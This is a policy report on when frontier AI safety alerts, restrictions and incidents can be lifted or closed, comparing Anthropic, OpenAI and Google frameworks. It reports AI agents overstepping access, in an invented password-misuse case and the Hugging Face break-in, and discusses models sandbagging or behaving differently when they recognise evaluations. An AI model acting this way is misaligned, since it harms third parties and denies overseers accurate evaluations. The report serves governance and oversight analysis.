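# When a Frontier AI Safety Alert Can Be Lifted and an AI Incident Closed

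## What alerts, restrictions and incidents are, and what it means to end each

A frontier AI safety alert is a formal finding that an advanced AI model has, or may have, abilities dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. Either can lead a developer or a government to impose restrictions, such as a pause in training, a short list of permitted users or a ban. To lift an alert or restriction is to end it, and to close an incident is to decide formally that it needs no further response beyond ordinary monitoring. Since 2023 developers and legislators have written many rules for how alerts, restrictions and incident responses start, but much less about how they end, so whoever must decide whether to lift or close one often has to write the conditions for doing so.

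### Frontier models and the tests developers run on them

"Frontier model" is a loose name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, summarise a stricter definition from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Under that law, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later training that modifies it. A foundation model is one that learns from a broad body of data, produces general output and adapts to many distinct tasks. The threshold measures only the computation used in training, so testing is still needed to learn what a model can do.

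Most large developers have published a policy on such testing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A developer usually begins with a threat model, meaning a plausible path from an AI system to a catastrophe. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The developer then works out which abilities a model would need to play its part in that path, and uses them to set a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. Nine of the twelve policies have such thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, is the ability to give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological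 or chemical threat.

No single test measures an ability like that, so developers combine several. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, which measure how much novices benefit from access to a model. It also tested whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Seven of the policies commit developers to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless.

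Testing takes time, and a developer that discovers a dangerous ability only after the model has acquired it will be late with its safeguards. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described Google DeepMind's first answer to this problem. The company planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to be alerted before a model reached a capability threshold. The score that triggers such a warning is an alert threshold, and it is deliberately set below the capability threshold. For example, if the capability threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, the alert threshold might be success on half of a set of smaller hacking tasks. A model that solves 60% of those tasks has passed the alert threshold, but nobody yet knows whether it could break into the network.

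The gap between the two thresholds affects both when an alert starts and when it can end. Under the plan that Dragan and colleagues described, a developer would apply safeguards once a model passed the early warning tests. A developer can therefore restrict a model that has never shown the dangerous ability. If more thorough testing later shows that the model falls well short of that ability, the developer has a reason to lift the alert. A developer that has seen the model break into the network can't lift the alert for that reason.

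### A property, an event and a decision

A capability alert is a finding about a model's abilities. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, stay the same until someone changes them, so a model that could write a working cyberattack in March can still write one in September. Six months without an incident may mean that the safeguards held or that nobody tried, but they are not evidence that the ability has gone. An alert loses its basis if better tests show that the finding was wrong, or if the developer changes the model enough to remove the ability. Safeguards lower the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once they are in place, but they do not change the underlying ability.

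An incident is an event that can end, but people disagree about which events count. Gomez and colleagues trace the disagreement through several institutions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection of cases, also includes alleged harms and near-harms. This report uses "incident" for any case in which a system acted outside its authorised limits, whether or not anyone can show damage, and "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but did not. If only harm counted, a response could stop when the harm stopped, but under this definition someone also has to show that the system is back within its limits.

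Even a well-defined event rarely ends all at once. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four layers, each depending on the one before it.

| Layer of recovery | Question | When an assessor can usually answer |
|---|---|---|
| Process containment | Can anyone halt the process that produces the harm? | Within hours |
| Control restoration | Can the responsible party direct, modify or shut down the system again? | Days to weeks |
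| Technical restoration | Can anyone recover the earlier weights, data and system behaviour? | Weeks to months |
| Societal restoration | Can institutions, markets and public trust return to their earlier state? | Possibly years |

An AI incident could be over at its source while its effects on public trust continue. If an attacker poisons a model's training data with false material, the developer can block the source within hours, but only retraining will remove what the model has already learned from it from the weights. If people have meanwhile stopped trusting what AI systems tell them, retraining will not restore that trust.

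Some harms have no distinct start or end, so the ordinary idea of closing an incident doesn't fit them. Gomez and colleagues call these harms standing conditions and give the example of psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

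A restriction is a decision that someone can reverse at any time, for good or bad reasons. Reversing it does not change what the model can do or what happened in an incident.

An alert, a restriction and an incident can end months apart, as an invented case shows. On 2 March a developer's tests show that its new model has reached the capability threshold for cyberattacks. The developer raises a capability alert and restricts the model to forty vetted customers. On 10 May an AI agent running on the model at one of those customers finds a password in a log file and uses it to enter a supplier's server. The developer cuts the agent off the same day, changes the way agents receive passwords, repeats the scenario to check the fix, and closes the incident on 20 June. A newspaper that reported an "all clear" that day would be wrong, because the alert and the restriction are still in force. The restriction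 ends on 1 October, when a new system for blocking cyberattack requests has passed its tests and the developer opens the model to the public. The alert remains because the model itself is still as capable of breaking into a server as it was in March. It may stay in force until the developer retires the model.

The order can vary. For instance, a company might restore public access while it is still investigating an incident, if it has already switched off the feature that caused the problem.

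### What it costs to end too early or too late

The most obvious risk of ending too early is that the harm happens again. Suppose a developer closes an incident after stopping the agent that misbehaved, but doesn't fix the fault that let it misbehave. Another agent may then misbehave because of the same fault. By then the investigators have moved to other work and the extra monitoring may be off.

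The stakes are much higher when the harm is permanent. Gomez and colleagues borrow an argument from environmental economics, which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out in 1974. When an action may do irreversible damage and its effects are uncertain, waiting has value because it keeps open the option of acting differently once better information arrives. Economists call this the quasi-option value. To apply it, Gomez and colleagues define *D* as the fraction of the change from the pre-incident state that cannot be undone. An assessor estimates *D* separately at each of the four layers, from 0 (complete recovery) to 1 (no recovery). If an incident is contained but the developer has permanently lost control of the system, *D* is near 0 for containment and 1 for control. The true values are unknown on the first day, so the assessor starts with *D*-ceiling, the highest value consistent with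 the first reports, and lowers it only as evidence comes in.

They devised this for the opening hours of an incident and warn there against "premature downgrading". The same reasoning applies at the end of one: a case should keep its serious classification until somebody has ruled out the worst outcome, even if a deadline has passed. Waiting therefore has some value, but a decision-maker still has to weigh it against the harm that waiting could cause. Much also depends on whether lifting the restriction can be reversed. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can reimpose a restriction within hours, but one that has published the weights cannot withdraw them.

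Ending an alert or restriction too late does harm that is easier to overlook, because it builds gradually and nobody reports it as an incident. People lose the use of the system. Dragan and colleagues acknowledged that safeguards may slow innovation and make capabilities less widely accessible. A pause on all use of a model also stops researchers from studying its faults, including the one that led to the pause. In public health, the International Health Regulations, the treaty rules for disease outbreaks that cross borders, address similar harm. Their stated purpose includes avoiding unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade.

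Gomez and colleagues also note that escalating on weak evidence can reduce confidence in the whole process if AI turns out to have played no part. They see a related problem with ongoing harms. A chatbot used worldwide will continue to cause some psychological harm, so a rule triggered by the existence of such harm would leave it "permanently escalated" and make the label meaningless. They propose that the alarm respond to an abnormal rise in harm. They do not recommend ignoring the ongoing harm, because that would hide any worsening.

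People may also be less willing to raise an alert if it has no defined way to end. The developer is usually the first to see a hazard, and Gomez and colleagues observe that developers have the least institutional incentive to report what they see. A developer that expects an open-ended restriction to follow has one more reason not to report it, though this is an inference that no experiment supports.

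Closing too early mostly hurts outsiders who had no say in the decision, while closing too late mostly hurts the developer and its customers, who will push for closure.

### Many rules for starting, few for ending

METR's comparison of the twelve policies gives a rough measure of the imbalance. It identifies nine common elements, including conditions for halting deployment, which nine policies set, and conditions for halting development, which eight set. None of the nine elements is a set of conditions for starting again. Some policies do imply when a halt would end. In the version METR examined, OpenAI committed not to deploy models at its High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". Evidence would therefore have to show that the risks had fallen, but the wording doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. Reporting laws similarly include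 definitions and deadlines for notifying an incident, but little on what would resolve it.

The paper by Gomez and colleagues is a good place to look for rules on ending, because few people have tried to specify incident decisions in such detail. The team, from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, wanted to establish when an AI incident needs international coordination. They reviewed AI regulation and incident rules from fields such as health, finance, nuclear safety and aviation, and reduced 27 candidate considerations to eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

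1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Is the system in scope?
3. Does an immediate trigger apply? The triggers are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment, and a developer's lack of confirmed ability to intervene in or shut down its system.
4. Does the incident belong to a wider pattern?
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale?
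6. Does stopping or responding to its spread across borders require international coordination?
7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries?
8. Does a near miss point to a weakness that other systems may share?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes: escalate the incident, issue an alert to other countries, or discard the case. (An "alert" here is a notice about an incident, not a capability alert.) The team applied the sequence to ten documented incidents and escalated five, including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code and the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's Grok. Two led to alerts. The team discarded the other three, including a military targeting case that they ruled out of scope, although the second criterion as written excludes no field. This is a limited test because it covers only ten cases, and the people who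 judged them also designed the criteria.

None of the eight criteria concerns ending a response. The three outcomes are all decisions about whether to begin one, and the team's account of older systems also focuses on how responses begin. It covers the rule that a country must notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak within 24 hours if it answers "yes" to two of four questions, and the five criteria for fully mobilising humanitarian agencies, but not how either emergency ends. The team set out to improve detection, so this is a limit of scope. Gomez and Machado's shorter summary of the work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, lists the next steps as finding where frameworks miss incidents, settling definitions and filling gaps in data, but not developing criteria for ending a response.

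Ending an escalation when its trigger no longer applies would supply only some of the missing rules. It works for criteria that can cease to be met, since a developer can regain the ability to shut down its system and harm can stop spreading. Other criteria concern past events. Once harm has reached level 4 or occurred in two countries, that remains true, so an incident escalated on those grounds would remain escalated indefinitely.

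In Gomez and colleagues' framework, an assessor groups an incident with earlier ones only if they share a root cause and fall within about 30, 60 or 90 days of each other, depending on the type of cause. Gomez and colleagues admit that these windows can expire before the evidence arrives. For example, analysts linked a set of influence campaigns to Russian military intelligence only months or years after some of the individual incidents. The framework has no mechanism for reopening an expired window.

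The other passage concerns harm that nobody can fully undo at a reasonable cost. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues propose a "target state" at which an incident counts as remediated even though some harm remains. They take the idea from the clean-up of polluted land, where a regulator may require complete restoration or accept a level of contamination that suits the land's future use. A target state would largely serve as a closing condition, but they give no test for whether a developer has reached it.

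## Setting the closing conditions in advance or after the event

A developer can write closing conditions before an alert or incident occurs or while the case is open. A developer that writes them early doesn't yet know which model it will hold back or how much a delay will cost, whereas one that waits knows what went wrong and what it has to repair. Anthropic and OpenAI both set some conditions in advance and began revising them in 2026, so there is now a little evidence for testing the arguments.

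### Why fix the conditions in advance

A pause becomes more expensive the longer it lasts. The developer keeps paying for staff and computers while customers leave and competitors release new models. Anyone who writes the closing conditions six weeks into a pause knows what each additional test will cost, and has a reason to ask for fewer.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, describes his own experience of this kind of pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the earlier version, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked those capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions,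 but he wanted to remove the pressure.

A developer that chooses its test after seeing the results can choose one that the model passes. Suppose a developer has ten imperfect tests, each with a 10% chance of passing an unsafe model. If it names one test in advance, an unsafe model has a 10% chance of getting through. If it runs all ten and then decides which to rely on, the chance that at least one passes an unsafe model is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming the tests err independently. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who sincerely believe that a model is safe will find reasons to trust the test that supports that belief.

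Setting closing conditions in advance also helps outsiders, who can hold a company only to what it wrote down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that an explicit limit on acceptable risk makes any later weakening of that limit visible. If a developer writes the conditions after the event, outsiders can check whether it met them, but not whether it would have set stricter ones beforehand.

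### Why fixed conditions can fail

A developer that sets closing conditions in advance may not foresee the actual hazard. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. A closing condition based on the same ranking of risks could have required excellent monitoring in those two areas and none in some of the tests.

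Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers score models, also become less informative over time. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic had a similar problem in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer use them to argue that the risk was low, but the passes didn't establish that the risk was high either. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said that it had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. If a developer may lift an alert only when a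 model fails a quick biology test, the alert will never end, however low the real danger is.

Staff can also satisfy a fixed condition while much of the risk remains. Karnofsky calls this "goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. His example is Anthropic's "ASL-3" security standard, which was meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Much of the effort to meet it went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's network. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against Anthropic's own technical experts.

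Karnofsky's account of the pressure counts against setting conditions in advance as well as for it. The pressure existed because the policy had already fixed the consequence of an unwelcome finding. If a preset rule settles whether to pause, people who want to continue have a strong incentive to dispute whether the model has crossed the threshold. Setting the rule in advance therefore helps much less if the same people also decide whether the model has crossed it.

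### Risk thresholds and the twelve frameworks

Researchers on risk management suggest setting a risk tolerance, which is more durable than a test. A risk tolerance, or risk threshold, is the greatest probability of a given harm that a developer will accept, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. Stelling and colleagues draw on a scheme that Siméon Campos and others proposed in 2025, using practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking. The developer first states its tolerance, then chooses a "key risk indicator", which is a proxy for the level of danger, and a "key control indicator", which measures how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a matching value, and the developer must explain why that match keeps residual risk within the tolerance. If the developer can't reach the required control value,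 it pauses until it can.

For example, a hypothetical developer might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps to cause an attack killing a thousand people. It could measure risk by the model's score on a biology test, and control by the share of dangerous requests that its safeguards block. If a model scores above 60%, the pause lasts until the safeguards block 99.9% of such requests. When the biology test no longer measures risk well, the developer can replace it and recalculate both thresholds without changing the tolerance. The calculation is the weak point, because there is no long record of AI-assisted attacks from which to estimate the probability.

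Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria derived from this scheme. Anthropic had the highest overall score (34%) and Cohere the lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest in governance (who decides and who checks the decision), at 75% against 20%.

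Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. An outsider couldn't use such wording to establish whether a pause should have started, let alone whether it should have ended.

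The team scored written commitments, so a careful company with a thin document would do badly. Scoring 780 combinations of company and criterion also took a good deal of judgement, and low marks may also reflect how young the field is. Still, the study shows that none of the twelve companies had fully fixed its conditions in advance, so the events of 2026 are only a partial test of doing so.

Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The risk of a fine may discourage developers from committing to precise closing conditions, although the study doesn't test whether this has happened.

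### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its policy, a set of conditional commitments tied to capability thresholds. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. This also implied a closing condition, that the pause would end once the safeguards had caught up.

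The pledge always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces its history. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then also press the US government to regulate.

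Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic kept its existing protections and divided the rest of the policy into steps it would take whatever others did and recommendations for the whole industry. It moved protection against theft of model weights by state-level attackers into the recommendations. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards that it could lower if competitors did less, whereas it now starts from a lower level that it will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead.

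Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could not meet some of the later requirements alone. For the third reason, it cited the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest of its own security levels "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Karnofsky added that pausing alone would achieve little, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity.

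Readers who replied to Karnofsky on the forum LessWrong objected more to the broken expectation than to the reasoning. One argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the conditional structure, and believed that people had relied on that structure when making career decisions. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

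Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, although the company will largely be "grading its own homework".

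The critics have the stronger argument about the word "commitment", and Anthropic's own log of amendments (Anthropic, 2026) supports them because it contains smaller changes of the same kind. In 2024 the company admitted finishing a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the security standard had to withstand. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one.

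All three changes eased a requirement at about the time it became difficult to meet, which conditions set in advance should prevent. Each change may still have been sensible, since rushed tests are often done badly.

After dropping the pledge, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said no safety incident had prompted the delay. A company can evidently pause without a prior pledge, but it can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

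### OpenAI's competitor clause and its rewrite

OpenAI took a different approach to the problem of competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety policy, sets out in advance when the company may loosen its requirements. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system at the High or Critical capability threshold without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area, but only on these conditions:

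- OpenAI assesses that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim.

The duty to acknowledge the change is valuable because outsiders would at least know that it had happened. The other conditions are weaker than they look. If a competitor's model already helps anyone attack a power station on request, a second unguarded model adds relatively little to the overall risk. The worse the competitor's behaviour, the more OpenAI can loosen its safeguards without meaningfully increasing that risk. Requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the competitor also sets a low floor. If the competitor blocks 20%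 of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%, OpenAI could drop to 25% and still be more protective. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let a whole industry weaken its standards together. The clause also has no provision for restoring the safeguards if the competitor later improves.

OpenAI wrote that if a model reached its highest threshold, Critical, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could therefore satisfy the condition by writing the missing standard itself. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse at the lower, High level.

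OpenAI was already developing its Astra model when it announced an update to its safety framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August it announced that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in, the evidence on Astra and the rapid progress of its internal research as reasons for the change. It wanted an approach that covered all of training and extended beyond the existing framework.

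On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for the model to be released. It made both judgements under the Preparedness Framework and did not mention a new version of the framework.

To its credit, OpenAI tightened its controls within days and didn't wait for an amendment. It could hardly have specified all of them in 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in exposed the gaps. But it was deciding how much protection a Critical model needed while the release of a finished product depended on the answer. The people who set that standard knew how capable Astra was and what would be lost by further delay.

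By November the company had added more structure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases and a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, "may" review those decisions, so an outsider still can't tell which decisions it will review.

### Fixing the standard and leaving the tests open

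These cases suggest a compromise in which a developer fixes the standard, the burden of proof and the decision-maker in advance, but lets the tests change. The developer can tighten the conditions immediately but loosen them only slowly, in public and after review.

The standard describes the result that matters, such as a maximum level of residual risk, without naming a benchmark. Anthropic set one of its published safety goals this way. In February 2026 it committed to building an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The goal left Anthropic free to choose the technique. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had met the goal on 6 October, and it keeps the original wording and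 target date on the page. Anthropic judged its own success, so the record is a better model for publishing a standard than for deciding whether a developer has met it.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear, which Anthropic says is often. After an ambiguous result, a restriction stays in place if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but ends if someone else has to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic followed the first, more cautious rule when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold.

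A closing condition should name the office that makes the decision and a successor to it, because companies reorganise. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team a month earlier. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The office should also have some independence. Anthropic took a step towards this in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its board, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports.

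Outsiders also need to be able to repeat the measurement. In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on AI capabilities that could change as confidence in safety techniques grew. They suggested basing these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code and that third parties can't verify them. If only the developer can produce a number, the developer can loosen a limit without changing the written rule.

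Loosening a requirement should be harder than tightening one, because a mistaken loosening is more likely to allow irreversible harm. But if requirements are easy to add and hard to remove, poor ones will accumulate, and a developer may hesitate to add a useful one for fear of never getting rid of it. Karnofsky wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. A fixed waiting period with a guaranteed decision at the end partly achieves this.

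### One closing condition written three ways

The developer in the earlier invented case restricted its model to forty vetted customers because the model could carry out cyberattacks. Its closing condition for that restriction could be vague:

> We will open the model to the public when we are confident that our safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of misuse.

The developer hardly needs to game this condition. It can announce that it is confident, and nobody can prove otherwise. A measurable version is harder to satisfy by announcement:

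> We will open the model to the public when our safeguards block at least 99% of the 2,000 attack requests in our test set.

An outsider who has the test set can now check the claim, but the developer can train its safeguards on those 2,000 requests or close copies of them. It can also fill the set with crude requests that any filter would catch. Even if the developer does neither, passing the test may not show that the safeguards would stop a real attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, which a set of single requests doesn't test.

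The last version adds a standard, a decision-maker and a rule for amendments:

> We will open the model to the public when skilled attackers can no longer use it to break into well-defended systems. We must prove this, and an unclear result leaves the restriction in place. The model passes the current test if an outside team spends 500 hours trying to use it this way without success. The board's safety committee decides. We may add a test at any time, but we may remove or ease one only after we publish the old and new wording with our reasons, wait 60 days and get the agreement of a reviewer whom management cannot dismiss. The reviewer must answer within those 60 days.

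The 500 hours and 60 days are illustrative, and a real developer would have to justify its own figures. The developer could still game this version by hiring a weak team, so the reviewer should have to approve the team. It could also propose an easier test on the first day of every restriction, so that the 60 days have run out by the time it wants to reopen. The reviewer can refuse the easier test, but will face the same arguments about cost as the developer's own staff.

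The developer could also present a replacement test as an improvement when it is harder in one respect and easier in another. The rule therefore lets the developer add tests freely but treats every removal as a loosening, so an old test stays in force beside the new one until the reviewer agrees to drop it. OpenAI does something similar when it checks that Astra's safeguards still stop every workaround found in earlier rounds of testing. The drawback is that tests accumulate, and some will no longer be very informative.

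## Lifting an alert raised by a model's capabilities

Before anyone can write closing conditions for a capability alert, they have to know what could end it. There are four possibilities:

1. Further testing shows that the model did not reach the capability threshold.
2. The finding stands, but safeguards lower the residual risk enough for the developer to lift the restriction.
3. The world changes, for example because defenders repair the weaknesses that the model could exploit.
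4. The developer withdraws the model.

New test results can justify lifting the alert itself, but safeguards can justify lifting only the restriction. A change in the wider world might justify lifting either. Neither is needed if the model is withdrawn and no copy remains in use.

### Testing that shows the model fell short

A developer that uses alert thresholds should expect some false alarms, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company handles them. Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It designs each alert threshold to flag a model that could reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Once a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how far it is from the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and draw up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, but if staff conclude that the risk is acceptable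 and the model is still well short of the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

In the earlier example, the alert threshold is half of a set of small hacking tasks, and a model solves 60%. Specialists spend a month helping the model attack a well-defended company network, and it never gets beyond the first server. They estimate that a model able to break in would solve about 90% of the small tasks. If scores rise by about 10 points between assessments, the developer can raise the alert threshold to 80% and still get a warning in time. If scores start rising by 20 points, it has to lower the threshold to 70%. The 90% estimate is weak because no model has yet broken in, so the specialists have nothing to check it against. If the real figure is 75%, a model could cross the capability threshold without setting off the new alert.

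Correcting a finding does not always remove every safeguard. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels", which a later update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. A model that falls short of the critical level for biology may still reach the tracked one, so Google might reduce its safeguards without dropping them. Hacking has no tracked level, so Google has no lower tier to apply if staff find that a model is below the critical level there.

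OpenAI also tests in two stages. Automated tests come first, and the company decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If the result is worrying or unclear, its Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a trial by human experts, a laboratory study or an outside assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, says that some of the company's tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has.

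### Why a low score is weak evidence

Drawing out a model's full abilities, which researchers call elicitation, takes skill and money. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, at the most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because better software may later raise the same model's score. A finding that a model fell short should therefore have an expiry date, or the model should at least be retested whenever elicitation improves.

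It matters a great deal which version of a model is tested. OpenAI's published hacking scores for Astra reflect access through Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for defensive security work, not the ordinary product. A test of the ordinary product might mostly measure its refusals. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to switch off the protections on its online service when it tests a model for public download, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Anyone who downloads the model could run it without those protections.

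Google makes a partial exception for the automation of AI research. Outsiders may try much harder than Google's testers did to get a model's help with a weapon, but Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research. It can therefore also look at how much its models have accelerated its own work.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. According to the news outlet Transformer, OpenAI's system card for Astra, the technical report released with the model, describes it as remarkably aware of being evaluated. The worry is that Astra behaves well because it recognises the test. A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could hide what it can do.

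OpenAI calls this kind of underperformance sandbagging. Under its framework, testers can either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper bound for what the model would have scored. For example, if a model solves 70% of difficult programming tasks but only 20% of hacking tasks that need similar skills, testers might assume it can solve 70% of the hacking tasks too. This comparison doesn't help if the model underperforms on everything, because testers then have no score that reflects its true ability.

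An invented example shows how much these problems matter. Of 200 models that have reached an alert threshold, 100 are dangerous because they have also crossed the capability threshold. Testers correctly flag 80 of those 100 and wrongly flag 5 of the others. They clear the remaining 115 models, of which 20 (17%) are dangerous. If weak elicitation or sandbagging halves the testers' success, they flag only 40 of the dangerous models and clear 155 models, of which 60 (39%) are dangerous. Each cleared model would have the same reassuring test report in both cases.

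Whoever decides whether to lift the alert should ask whether the testers would have found the ability if the model had it. The developer can check this by running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability, or by training the ability into a copy and seeing whether the testers detect it. It can also let an outside team look for the ability in the least restricted version of the model. If nobody has done any of this, testing should continue even if the model scores low.

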